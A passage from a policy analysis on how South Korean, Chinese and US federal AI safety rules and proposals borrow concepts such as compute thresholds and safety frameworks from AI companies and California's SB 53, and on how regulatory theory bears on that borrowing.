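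Participation has grown mostly because the scheme now extends far beyond frontier developers. The OECD doesn't verify what companies report about themselves, and recognition under the scheme doesn't certify that an organisation follows the G7 code. Customers have to look elsewhere to confirm a company's claims.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report. Its second edition came out in February 2026, with Britain's AI Security Institute as secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, South Korea, India and the EU, nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it can make concepts familiar to officials. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singles out "dangerous capability thresholds and 'if-then' safety commitments" as practical approaches.

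Bengio and colleagues call company frameworks the most detailed voluntary form of risk management in use at AI companies, but say the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain and they don't fully match international standards. They also note that most frameworks give little attention to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images.

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the first. After consulting widely, its writers limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They reasonably left broader concerns to a separate UN panel, but officials who rely on this report alone will now find a set of risks much closer to the one in the company frameworks.

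### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the act regulates "high-impact" AI, generative AI and "high-performance" AI, which officials equate with frontier AI. AI is classed as high-impact based on its use and as high-performance based on the computation used to train it. The areas covered by the high-impact category include student assessment, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

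The act leaves the amount of computation to a government decree. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the science ministry's notice of the decree set the threshold at 10^26 cumulative operations or more, effectively the same as California's. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry then finalised the decree largely as drafted.

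The duties draw much less on company policies. According to a summary on a law blog at NYCU, a Taiwanese university, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. These duties apply directly, whereas in California most of a developer's duties depend on what it wrote in its own framework. The summary doesn't mention capability thresholds or a public framework. The blog's writer hoped the ministry would base the detailed methods on ISO/IEC standards.

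The shared threshold of 10^26 is therefore the main evidence of borrowing. It is stronger evidence here than it was for President Biden's 2023 order, when 10^26 was an obvious round number to choose. By November 2025, when the ministry published its draft, at least two models had passed 10^26 and the EU was using 10^25. A ministry choosing afresh would have had no particular reason to pick 10^26, so it probably followed the American examples. It may also have liked a high threshold because it would affect fewer companies. The AI Safety Institute in the article list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) is a clearer case of borrowing, since Britain had announced its own, as the world's first, in October 2023.

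South Korea was the first country to bring such safety duties into force. Officials called them a world first, but the EU's duties for the most capable models had begun to apply in August 2025, and California's framework duty began three weeks before Korea's.

For now, the duties have little force. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* promised at least a year without administrative fines, until late January 2027 at the earliest. The act also caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with $1 million in California. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that seek an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". But Yoo reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, so a company that ignores them is still breaking the law.

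*Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies complained that it would harm their competitiveness. The government's next changes to the decree, due in July 2026, concerned matters such as public purchasing of AI and people who have difficulty using it, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

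### China's translated terms and its own

Chinese texts are easy to misread in English translation. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a rule about politically sensitive content can look like a rule about dangerous capabilities. The phrase "frontier AI" is also weak evidence of borrowing from AI companies, since Chinese news reports were already using it for advanced research in 2018.

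In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies made legally non-binding safety pledges coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The alliance updated the pledges in 2025. The signatories included DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and test their models by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Seoul text also included red-teaming and transparency.

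The Chinese document most similar to the company frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Its yellow-line thresholds give early warning, and its red-line thresholds mark intolerable risk, the same idea as in the second Seoul paragraph. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and can go into routine use. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

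The laboratory applied these lines to recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported the same difficulty with their own thresholds. Besides capability, the Shanghai method considers the environment in which people use a model and the source of the threat. No law requires a company to adopt it.

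The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework has more official weight. China's main cybersecurity standards committee adopted version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. It is guidance for every sector, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see in it a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of openly released models, both familiar from Western frameworks. They also find the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. A Chinese expert quoted by China Daily said the new version aligned China more closely with international norms,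 but the concepts he named, "trustworthy AI and AI for good", were very general.

China's binding rules come from a different tradition. Companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) translates a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the standard's 2024 predecessor, a model was expected to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer, many of them political. This threshold is more exact than most Western ones, but it measures compliance with content rules, so a model could pass easily and still be able to help with a cyberattack. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the current standard's stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies release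 new models.

### Copying, shared sources and separate answers

The table compares the four sets of texts by concept.

| Concept | Britain | Seoul and Hiroshima | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Defined by comparison with the most advanced models | Nearly the British definition (Seoul) | "High-performance AI", from 10^26 operations | A term in the Shanghai framework |
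| Threshold of danger | Risk thresholds, with testable signs | Thresholds of intolerable risk, which each company sets (Seoul) | None in the main safety duties | Yellow and red lines (Shanghai) |
| Pause | Companies should prepare for one | Promised in the extreme (Seoul) | None in the main safety duties | Advised beyond a red line (Shanghai) |
| Company safety policy | Published at the government's request | Promised by 20 companies (Seoul) | Direct duty to manage risks | Pledges by 17 companies on teams and testing |
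| Reporting | Suggested, to governments and the public | Public reports that nobody verifies (Hiroshima) | Results go to the minister | Companies file algorithms with the authorities |
| Legal force | None | None | Law, with fines suspended | None for the frontier texts; binding rules on content |

Copying explains well how the practice spread from Anthropic to Britain and from Britain to Seoul. The British government acknowledged that companies were already using it, and the text agreed in Seoul repeats Britain's definition of frontier AI with two words added. South Korea's numerical threshold also looks copied, though from American law, while its rules on high-impact uses have more in common with the EU's AI Act.

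Shared sources better explain the Hiroshima code and the Shanghai framework. The G7 and the Seoul signatories both drew on the White House promises. A Concordia AI staff member was in the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report with people from universities and institutes in Europe and North America, which gave Concordia AI at least one direct link to researchers who study Western frameworks. China's content rules are a separate response to a different problem.

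Governments seem to have borrowed company concepts most freely in non-binding texts. When South Korea wrote enforceable duties, it kept the compute threshold but left out the capability threshold, and China's binding rules use neither. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but one plausible reason is that a government can easily recommend that companies judge their own models, whereas a ministry that has to enforce a duty wants something its officials can check.

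## How far the first laws shape the bills that follow

California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws before Congress did, so anyone drafting a federal bill in 2026 had state texts to copy. Early rules can also cause lock-in, meaning that they make later alternatives harder to adopt or less likely. Lock-in requires more than copying, because a legislature that borrows a definition can usually change it the next year unless something makes the change difficult.

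### How an early law becomes hard to replace

The first laws would shape later ones most directly through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress adopted California's definitions and barred states from writing their own, only Congress could correct a mistake in them. Congress could instead set a minimum and let states go further. More than a dozen groups asked the Senate for this in a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards rather than leave them to AI companies. Even Encode AI, which had co-sponsored California's SB 53 under the name Encode Justice, signed the letter and wanted more from Congress.

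Companies also have a reason to prefer the first laws' design, even if another would be safer. Anthropic and OpenAI could reuse much of their existing compliance documents under a similar federal law, while a law based on numerical risk limits or on STPA would require new work.

Finally, officials could come to agree on what "frontier safety" means. OpenAI lists the main risks as cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. It treats the protection of young people as a separate matter for the states. If most officials share such a list, a legislator who wants to add another risk would first have to argue that it belongs on the list.

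### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI calls its preferred route to a federal law "reverse federalism", in which states develop and refine a legal framework and Congress then adopts it nationally. OpenAI wants the three state laws to be the foundation of the federal law, "not its endpoint". Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI's main addition would require developers of the most capable models to get an evaluation from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

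If CAISI found that a model could help novices make a pathogen and recommended a stronger filter, the developer could refuse, publish the finding and its reasons for refusing, and release the model anyway. This arrangement still goes further than SB 53, which requires no government test. But the company would make the final decision, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that democratic governments must ultimately determine the safeguards.

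OpenAI's practical argument is that CAISI should build expertise before it takes on more responsibility. An understaffed agency that could block releases might delay many harmless ones. That is a good reason to wait before giving CAISI this power, but a weaker reason to stop states from acting in the meantime.

### What the FRONTIER Act copies

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in state laws. The Institute for Law & AI likewise compared the draft's transparency rules to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

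The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It uses California's wording to require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Its list of topics omits California's separate item on applying safeguards, but two later items still mention "such mitigation". The phrase looks like a leftover from editing an existing list.

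The sponsors also took the disclosure statement on a developer's owners and contacts from New York, and the yearly compliance audit from Illinois. The later states' additions reached Congress along with California's original design, so the first law didn't prevent later improvements.

The bill also changed some of the parts it borrowed. Its definition of catastrophic risk adds help with a "cyber weapon", so it could cover some human-directed attacks that SB 53's definition seems to miss, though the harm must still come from a single incident. The bill also identifies large developers partly by their spending. A company that earned $60 million over three years while spending $1.2 billion on AI would count as large under the bill but fall far below California's revenue threshold.

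### What the FRONTIER Act adds

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but an official could reject the vague wording that California may have to accept. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a developer that went 30 days without a framework could face up to $30 million in penalties.

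The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. It would report at least every six months on the adequacy of their safeguards and, unlike Illinois's auditors, of the frameworks themselves. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the requirement would apply to roughly five companies.

The bill defines "good enough" safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. This approach is easier to update, but it gives verifiers a very loose test. Two competent verifiers could value the same model's benefits so differently that one approved its safeguards and the other didn't.

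ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would still initially decide whether to release a risky model. The government could intervene only if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days in most cases. Keeping the model suspended would require a written finding every 90 days. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

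The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a highly capable model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1, would not be covered until Congress amended the law. Maldonado wanted Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The bill would instead entrench the compute threshold, the part of California's design that critics had attacked most.

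### The gap that preemption could leave

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill sets no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. A state could argue that the duties it already imposes aren't new, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as the clause's targets.

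The bill's sponsors want a single national standard and warn of a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A developer releases the same model in every state, so different rules could add cost without adding much safety. So far, though, the three state laws are very similar.

ARI objects that preemption would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the timetable would be:

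- 1 January 2027: the state duties covered by the clause end.
- 30 June 2027: the minimum requirements for frameworks are due.
- 1 January 2028: existing large developers must have published a framework and hired an auditor.
- A year after the first verifier with room for clients gets its licence: the largest developers must have hired one.

California already requires developers to have a framework, but for up to a year no US law would. The federal duty to publish transparency reports and the power to issue emergency orders would take effect immediately. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

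### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic described the draft as a version of proposals it was already promoting, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Under the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

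SB 53 uses these figures to define which dangers a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would use them to set when the government may act. Under either bill, an imminent attack likely to kill 40 people and cause $500 million in damage would not justify an order. California's legislators did not have such a power in mind when they chose the figures. Two bills that differ sharply on enforcement now both give the figures this new role, which is the clearest sign of lock-in so far.

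The two proposals differ over whether a department or a court decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court first. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

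Under the draft, evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributed its weaknesses to Anthropic's wish to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. Requiring court approval would protect against a politically motivated order, but it could take too long in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act avoids this delay by letting the government act first and giving the developer a quick hearing afterwards.

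After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that draws less on company frameworks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable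 steps.

A developer gains less from promising little under a duty of care, because it could follow its own vague framework perfectly and still breach the duty if its precautions were unreasonable. The drawback, as with New York's abandoned release ban, is uncertainty about what counts as reasonable.

The senators had published no text by mid-September. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how far the bill should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement even harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far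 from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### What each proposal kept

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new term begins on 3 January 2027.

| | OpenAI blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic draft |
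|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | No figure; covers "the most capable" models | Keeps 10^26 | No figure announced; covers the most advanced models | Press accounts mention none |
| Self-written framework | Keeps it | Keeps it, with federal minimum requirements | Duty of care is the main rule | Evaluators assess models and company practices |
| Catastrophic risk | Similar dangers, without SB 53's figures | Keeps SB 53's definition with small changes | Uses the term; no public definition | Keeps SB 53's figures as the test for blocking |
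| Licensing | CAISI certifies outside assessors | Government licenses verifiers | None announced | None; evaluators certify themselves |
| Binding standards | CAISI develops standards for assessments | Minimum requirements and a test of adequacy | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | Commerce Department can't set any |
| Power to block | None | Secretary of Commerce | Government, subject to court challenge | Court, at the government's request |
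| Status, December 2026 | Company proposal | In committee | No bill agreed by late September | Anthropic has promised a revision |

California's law seems to have shaped the scope of these proposals more than their enforcement. This could be because definitions are easy to copy and attract little opposition, while AI incidents in the summer of 2026 increased the demand for stronger enforcement powers. Some drafters may also think the definitions are good, though that is less plausible for the compute threshold, whose faults were well known by then.

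### Is SB 53 enough for the whole country?

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI argues that SB 53 lacks a systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises, a standard for how good those promises must be, an agency that can update the rules, and emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act at least partly fills all four gaps.

ARI's argument about updates is also a reason why a law that suits California might not suit Congress. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can probably amend SB 53 if necessary. Amending a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. An outdated definition would therefore do more damage in a federal act, especially if the act also stopped states from correcting it.

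Supporters of a modest law can reply that it produces the evidence for a stronger one. ARI itself calls SB 53 "a good first step", and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the same of that bill. The states' record partly supports this view, since Illinois added audits within ten months of Newsom signing SB 53.

But the reply holds only if legislators can act on the evidence when it arrives. California's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027. If Congress overrode the state laws before then, the FRONTIER Act's yearly reports could provide similar information from 2028, but only Congress could use it to strengthen the rules. The reply is therefore a better argument for modest state laws than for a modest federal law with permanent preemption. An end date like the one in the June draft would at least make Congress reconsider.

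### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In November 2026, a month after the leak, Dario Amodei called for stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. SB 53 has no such waiting period. His company, Anthropic, recommends the act's definition of catastrophic risk but has started to consider rules that go beyond the act's approach.

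Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Large developers can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than small ones. But the plan is aimed at frontier labs, and a law could exempt small companies through high spending thresholds, as the FRONTIER Act does. A waiting period would also hurt the leading developer most, because its rivals could use those months to catch up.

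The charge fits the October draft better, although safety advocates attacked that draft for the opposite reason from Sacks. They thought it would protect developers from the government by allowing lax audits and making it hard to block dangerous models. Anthropic could answer much of that criticism by accepting licensed evaluators and federal standards in its revised bill.

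## The arguments for and against borrowing, tested premise by premise

Long before anyone drafted an AI law, governments let companies in coal mining, banking and meat processing write some of their own safety rules. The results offer some evidence on whether lawmakers were wise to borrow from AI companies.

### The case for borrowing

The argument for basing AI law on company concepts has four premises:

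1. Developers know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models.
2. A law that uses developers' concepts gains some of that knowledge.
3. Companies comply sooner with duties they recognise.
4. Legislators can correct the law later if the concepts turn out to be wrong.

Two theories of regulation support this argument. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three ways to regulate a company. For a company that cooks chicken, a technology-based rule might specify the oven, and a performance-based rule would limit the bacteria in the finished product. A management-based rule would make the company work out where contamination could happen, write a plan to prevent it and keep records. SB 53's framework duty is mainly management-based.

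Coglianese and Lazer think this approach makes most sense where the other two don't work. A technology-based rule fails if companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one solution to suit them all. A performance-based rule fails if the government can't cheaply measure the harm. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. It has few developers and they use similar methods, but those methods change quickly and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe.

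The other theory is enforced self-regulation. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist Braithwaite proposed that the state make each company write rules for its own circumstances, and that it punish companies that broke their own rules. He wanted to avoid both the delays of detailed government regulation and the "naivete" of trusting companies to regulate themselves. SB 53 follows only part of the proposal.

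| Braithwaite's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The company writes its own rules | Yes, on ten topics |
| The legislature sets a minimum standard of safety | No, only the topics |
| An agency approves the rules or sends them back | No |
| The public comments on the proposed rules | No, but anyone can read the published framework |
| The company has its own independent inspectors | The company describes how it organises the work |
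| The chief inspector must tell the agency if managers overrule the inspectors | No, but the act protects some employees who report violations |
| The state can punish a breach | Yes, with up to $1 million per violation |

The missing approval step matters most, because it was Braithwaite's main protection against weak rules. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) later added the threat that the state would impose harsher rules of its own on a company that didn't propose adequate ones. California has no such rules in reserve. Even with these protections, Ayres and Braithwaite did not claim that enforced self-regulation was desirable in most circumstances.

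### Do developers know most?

The premise about developers' knowledge has good support. Law professor Reiss (2014) points out that an industry usually has information nobody else has, and more reason to share it with a friendly regulator. Braithwaite visited an Australian drug factory where three inspectors from the company's headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

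The best objection is that the company that knows most about a hazard also has the best opportunity to hide it, or to avoid looking for it. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company believes that studying its operations has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay up to that much for it. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a public danger that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix. The expected value falls to minus $100,000 (10% of $1 million, minus 10% of $2 million), so the company is better off not doing the study.

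A developer faces a similar choice if a positive test for a dangerous ability would delay a profitable release. It still has reasons to test, including its reputation and its staff's concern about the risk. But a regulator can't assume that the best-informed company will search hardest for evidence of danger. Developers also know much less about the hospitals and banks that use their models than about the models themselves. The premise is therefore strongest for the abilities of unreleased models, which outsiders can rarely test.

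### Does the law gain their knowledge?

A law can adopt a company's terms while the knowledge behind them stays in the company. The capability threshold gives officials a useful list of dangers and a sensible question to ask about each one. But to judge the answer, an official needs the test results and the training to interpret them, and SB 53 provides only summaries.

American mine safety shows how little a company's own plan may reveal. Braithwaite reported that about 90% of the dust control plans that coal mines submitted were agency questionnaires that the companies had filled in, so approving a plan usually took one official only a couple of days. These forms may have been enough for a well-understood hazard, but on a new hazard they would mostly repeat what the agency already knew. Brookings asks whether SB 53's transparency reports will likewise "drift toward boilerplate".

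Companies still publish long system cards, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet. But they disclose much of the useful detail voluntarily, so the law has produced less knowledge than the cards might suggest.

### Do companies comply sooner?

People probably do accept rules more readily when they helped to write them. Braithwaite quotes a drug company executive who said that if the company fudged a result, it was the health department's job to find out. Braithwaite hoped that companies would find it harder to take this attitude towards rules they had written themselves. Reiss adds that voluntary compliance is cheaper than enforcement and can be more effective.

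Massachusetts provides some evidence. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act makes companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and the state partly credited the law. But toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law.

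The objection is that companies follow their own plans when doing so suits them, as when using fewer chemicals saves a factory money. Coglianese and Lazer think companies more often have too little reason either to plan properly or to carry out the plan, in which case the regulator has to check both. Publishing a framework costs a leading AI developer little, but delaying a major release could cost it a great deal. Prompt compliance with a duty to publish is therefore weak evidence of how the company would behave if its own rules required a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their voluntary policies separate from their compliance documents, which suggests that companies are less comfortable with their usual promises once a state can enforce them.

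### Can legislators correct the law later?

SB 53's defenders can present the act as a way to gather evidence. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's report describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. A law that produces evidence is a reasonable response to this dilemma. The contributors say that some risks, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws, were hypothetical when the act passed but have since become documented concerns.

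But a law that is easy to change on paper may be hard to change in practice. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models drew this lesson from the history of the internet, where early design choices shaped what was possible later. California could amend SB 53 quite quickly, but it would also need evidence that the law isn't working, and the act produces little evidence about risks outside its definition of catastrophe.

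### The case against borrowing

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Company concepts reflect what their authors could see and what their companies could afford.
2. Legislators who adopt the concepts also adopt the omissions.
3. Once the concepts are in law, people find it harder to challenge them.
4. The omitted risks are important, and another approach would have covered them.

Its main theoretical support is legal endogeneity, the process by which organisations come to shape the meaning of the laws meant to control them. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied this process in American employment law in *When organizations rule*. Employers set up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which people inside the companies came to treat as signs of compliance with the law. Judges then began to do the same. An employee who sues over harassment might lose because her employer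 has a complaints procedure, even if the procedure doesn't work.

Companies' procedures usually become part of the law gradually, as judges decide what a general ban requires. With SB 53, much of this happened before any case reached a court, because legislators wrote the companies' procedure into the act.

### What the authors could see and afford

Developers can test a model in-house, but they can't easily observe what happens when a hospital relies on it, so it isn't surprising that they wrote frameworks about abilities they could test. Cost probably mattered too, since few companies committed to independent audits or risk committees.

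The objection to this premise is that AI companies didn't develop the concepts and frameworks alone. METR proposed the first safety framework, and most of the people who wrote the 2023 paper on frontier models worked outside AI companies. Some early promises could also have been very expensive to keep, notably Anthropic's implied promise to pause. It would be more accurate to credit a community of companies and researchers who shared a view of the main dangers. The omissions are just as large on this account, but simple self-interest is a less convincing explanation for them.

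### Did legislators copy the omissions?

Legislators sometimes went beyond the companies' frameworks, but not always. California left out bias and unreliable answers, as most company frameworks do, although its own analysts had described those problems. Europe's drafters added harmful manipulation to the list of risks, and Illinois added audits.

A legislature that borrows from company documents can therefore still add the risks they omit, but leaving those risks out is easier. Anyone who wants to add a risk has to draft a definition and argue for it, while the company documents already define and justify the risks they include. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that legislators failed to notice what was missing.

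### Does legal status protect the concepts from challenge?

Suppose attackers use a model to shut down a hospital, and the families of patients who died sue the developer for negligence. The developer shows the court its published safety framework, yearly reviews and transparency report. A judge with no training in AI could accept these documents as proof of reasonable care without asking whether the safeguards worked. This would be an example of the legal endogeneity that Edelman and colleagues describe.

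This is still a prediction, since California's framework duty is less than a year old. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof. A published framework can also harm a developer's case, because the families could use it to show that the developer knew about the danger or skipped a promised test. In employment law, companies' procedures could weaken an existing ban on discrimination. SB 53 contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, so companies' procedures have less to weaken.

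*Responsive Regulation* suggests a remedy, which Ayres and Braithwaite call tripartism. A public interest group would join the company and the regulator as a third party, with access to the same information and the power to take enforcement action itself. In a nursing home, for instance, an elected residents' council would attend the meeting where inspectors and managers agree on repairs.

Their reasoning is about bargaining. Suppose the law requires 10 units of safety, the company wants 4 and the regulator asks for 10. If they split the difference, the result is 7. If a group with equal influence joins and demands 14, the average is about 9.3, much closer to what the law requires. The group's presence can help even if the group is wrong about the proper level of safety.

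*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that this underrates the many subtle ways interest groups influence regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a group may lose touch with the people it represents, so they want rival groups to be able to replace it. They also say only trials can show where tripartism works. SB 53 isn't such a trial, because only the attorney general can seek the act's penalty.

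### Would another approach have covered more?

The final premise makes one claim about harm and another about the alternatives. The claim about harm is well supported, because criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. The omitted risks clearly matter, even if nobody can yet compare their total harm with the expected harm from a catastrophe.

It is much harder to show that another approach would have done better. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis might have identified the problem at the hospital with too few nurses checking the model's decisions, but it doesn't determine how much risk a legislature should accept. Rules for particular industries could cover the hospital but miss a stolen model. A broader law also has to pass, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required more of developers than SB 53 does and was still mainly about catastrophes.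 If the realistic alternative to SB 53 was no law, borrowing didn't remove any protection that Californians would otherwise have had.

But that defence works only if SB 53 doesn't make a broader law less likely, which is why lock-in matters so much to the case against borrowing.

### Value-at-risk

Banking regulators borrowed the concept of value-at-risk from industry in the 1990s, and it failed badly in the financial crisis of 2008. Value-at-risk estimates the most a bank should expect to lose over a given period, excluding a small percentage of the worst cases. J.P. Morgan helped spread the idea by publishing its own method, RiskMetrics, in 1994.

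A bank could calculate value-at-risk from its last 500 trading days. If it lost more than $10 million on five of those days, or 1%, its one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million. To estimate the ten-day figure, the bank can multiply by the square root of ten, which gives about $32 million.

The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sets rules for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. In 1993, it proposed a standard formula for trading risks. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed. Under its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank had to calculate its ten-day value-at-risk at the 99% level every day, using at least a year of data. It then needed capital of at least three times the average over the previous 60 trading days. American regulators proposed the same 99%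 level, ten-day period and one-year minimum for data, according to the Federal Register (1996).

These rules were much stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Supervisors compared each model's predictions with the bank's results, a check called backtesting. Even an accurate model should be wrong on about 1% of days, or two or three times a year. A bank whose model was wrong more often could face a multiplier higher than three.

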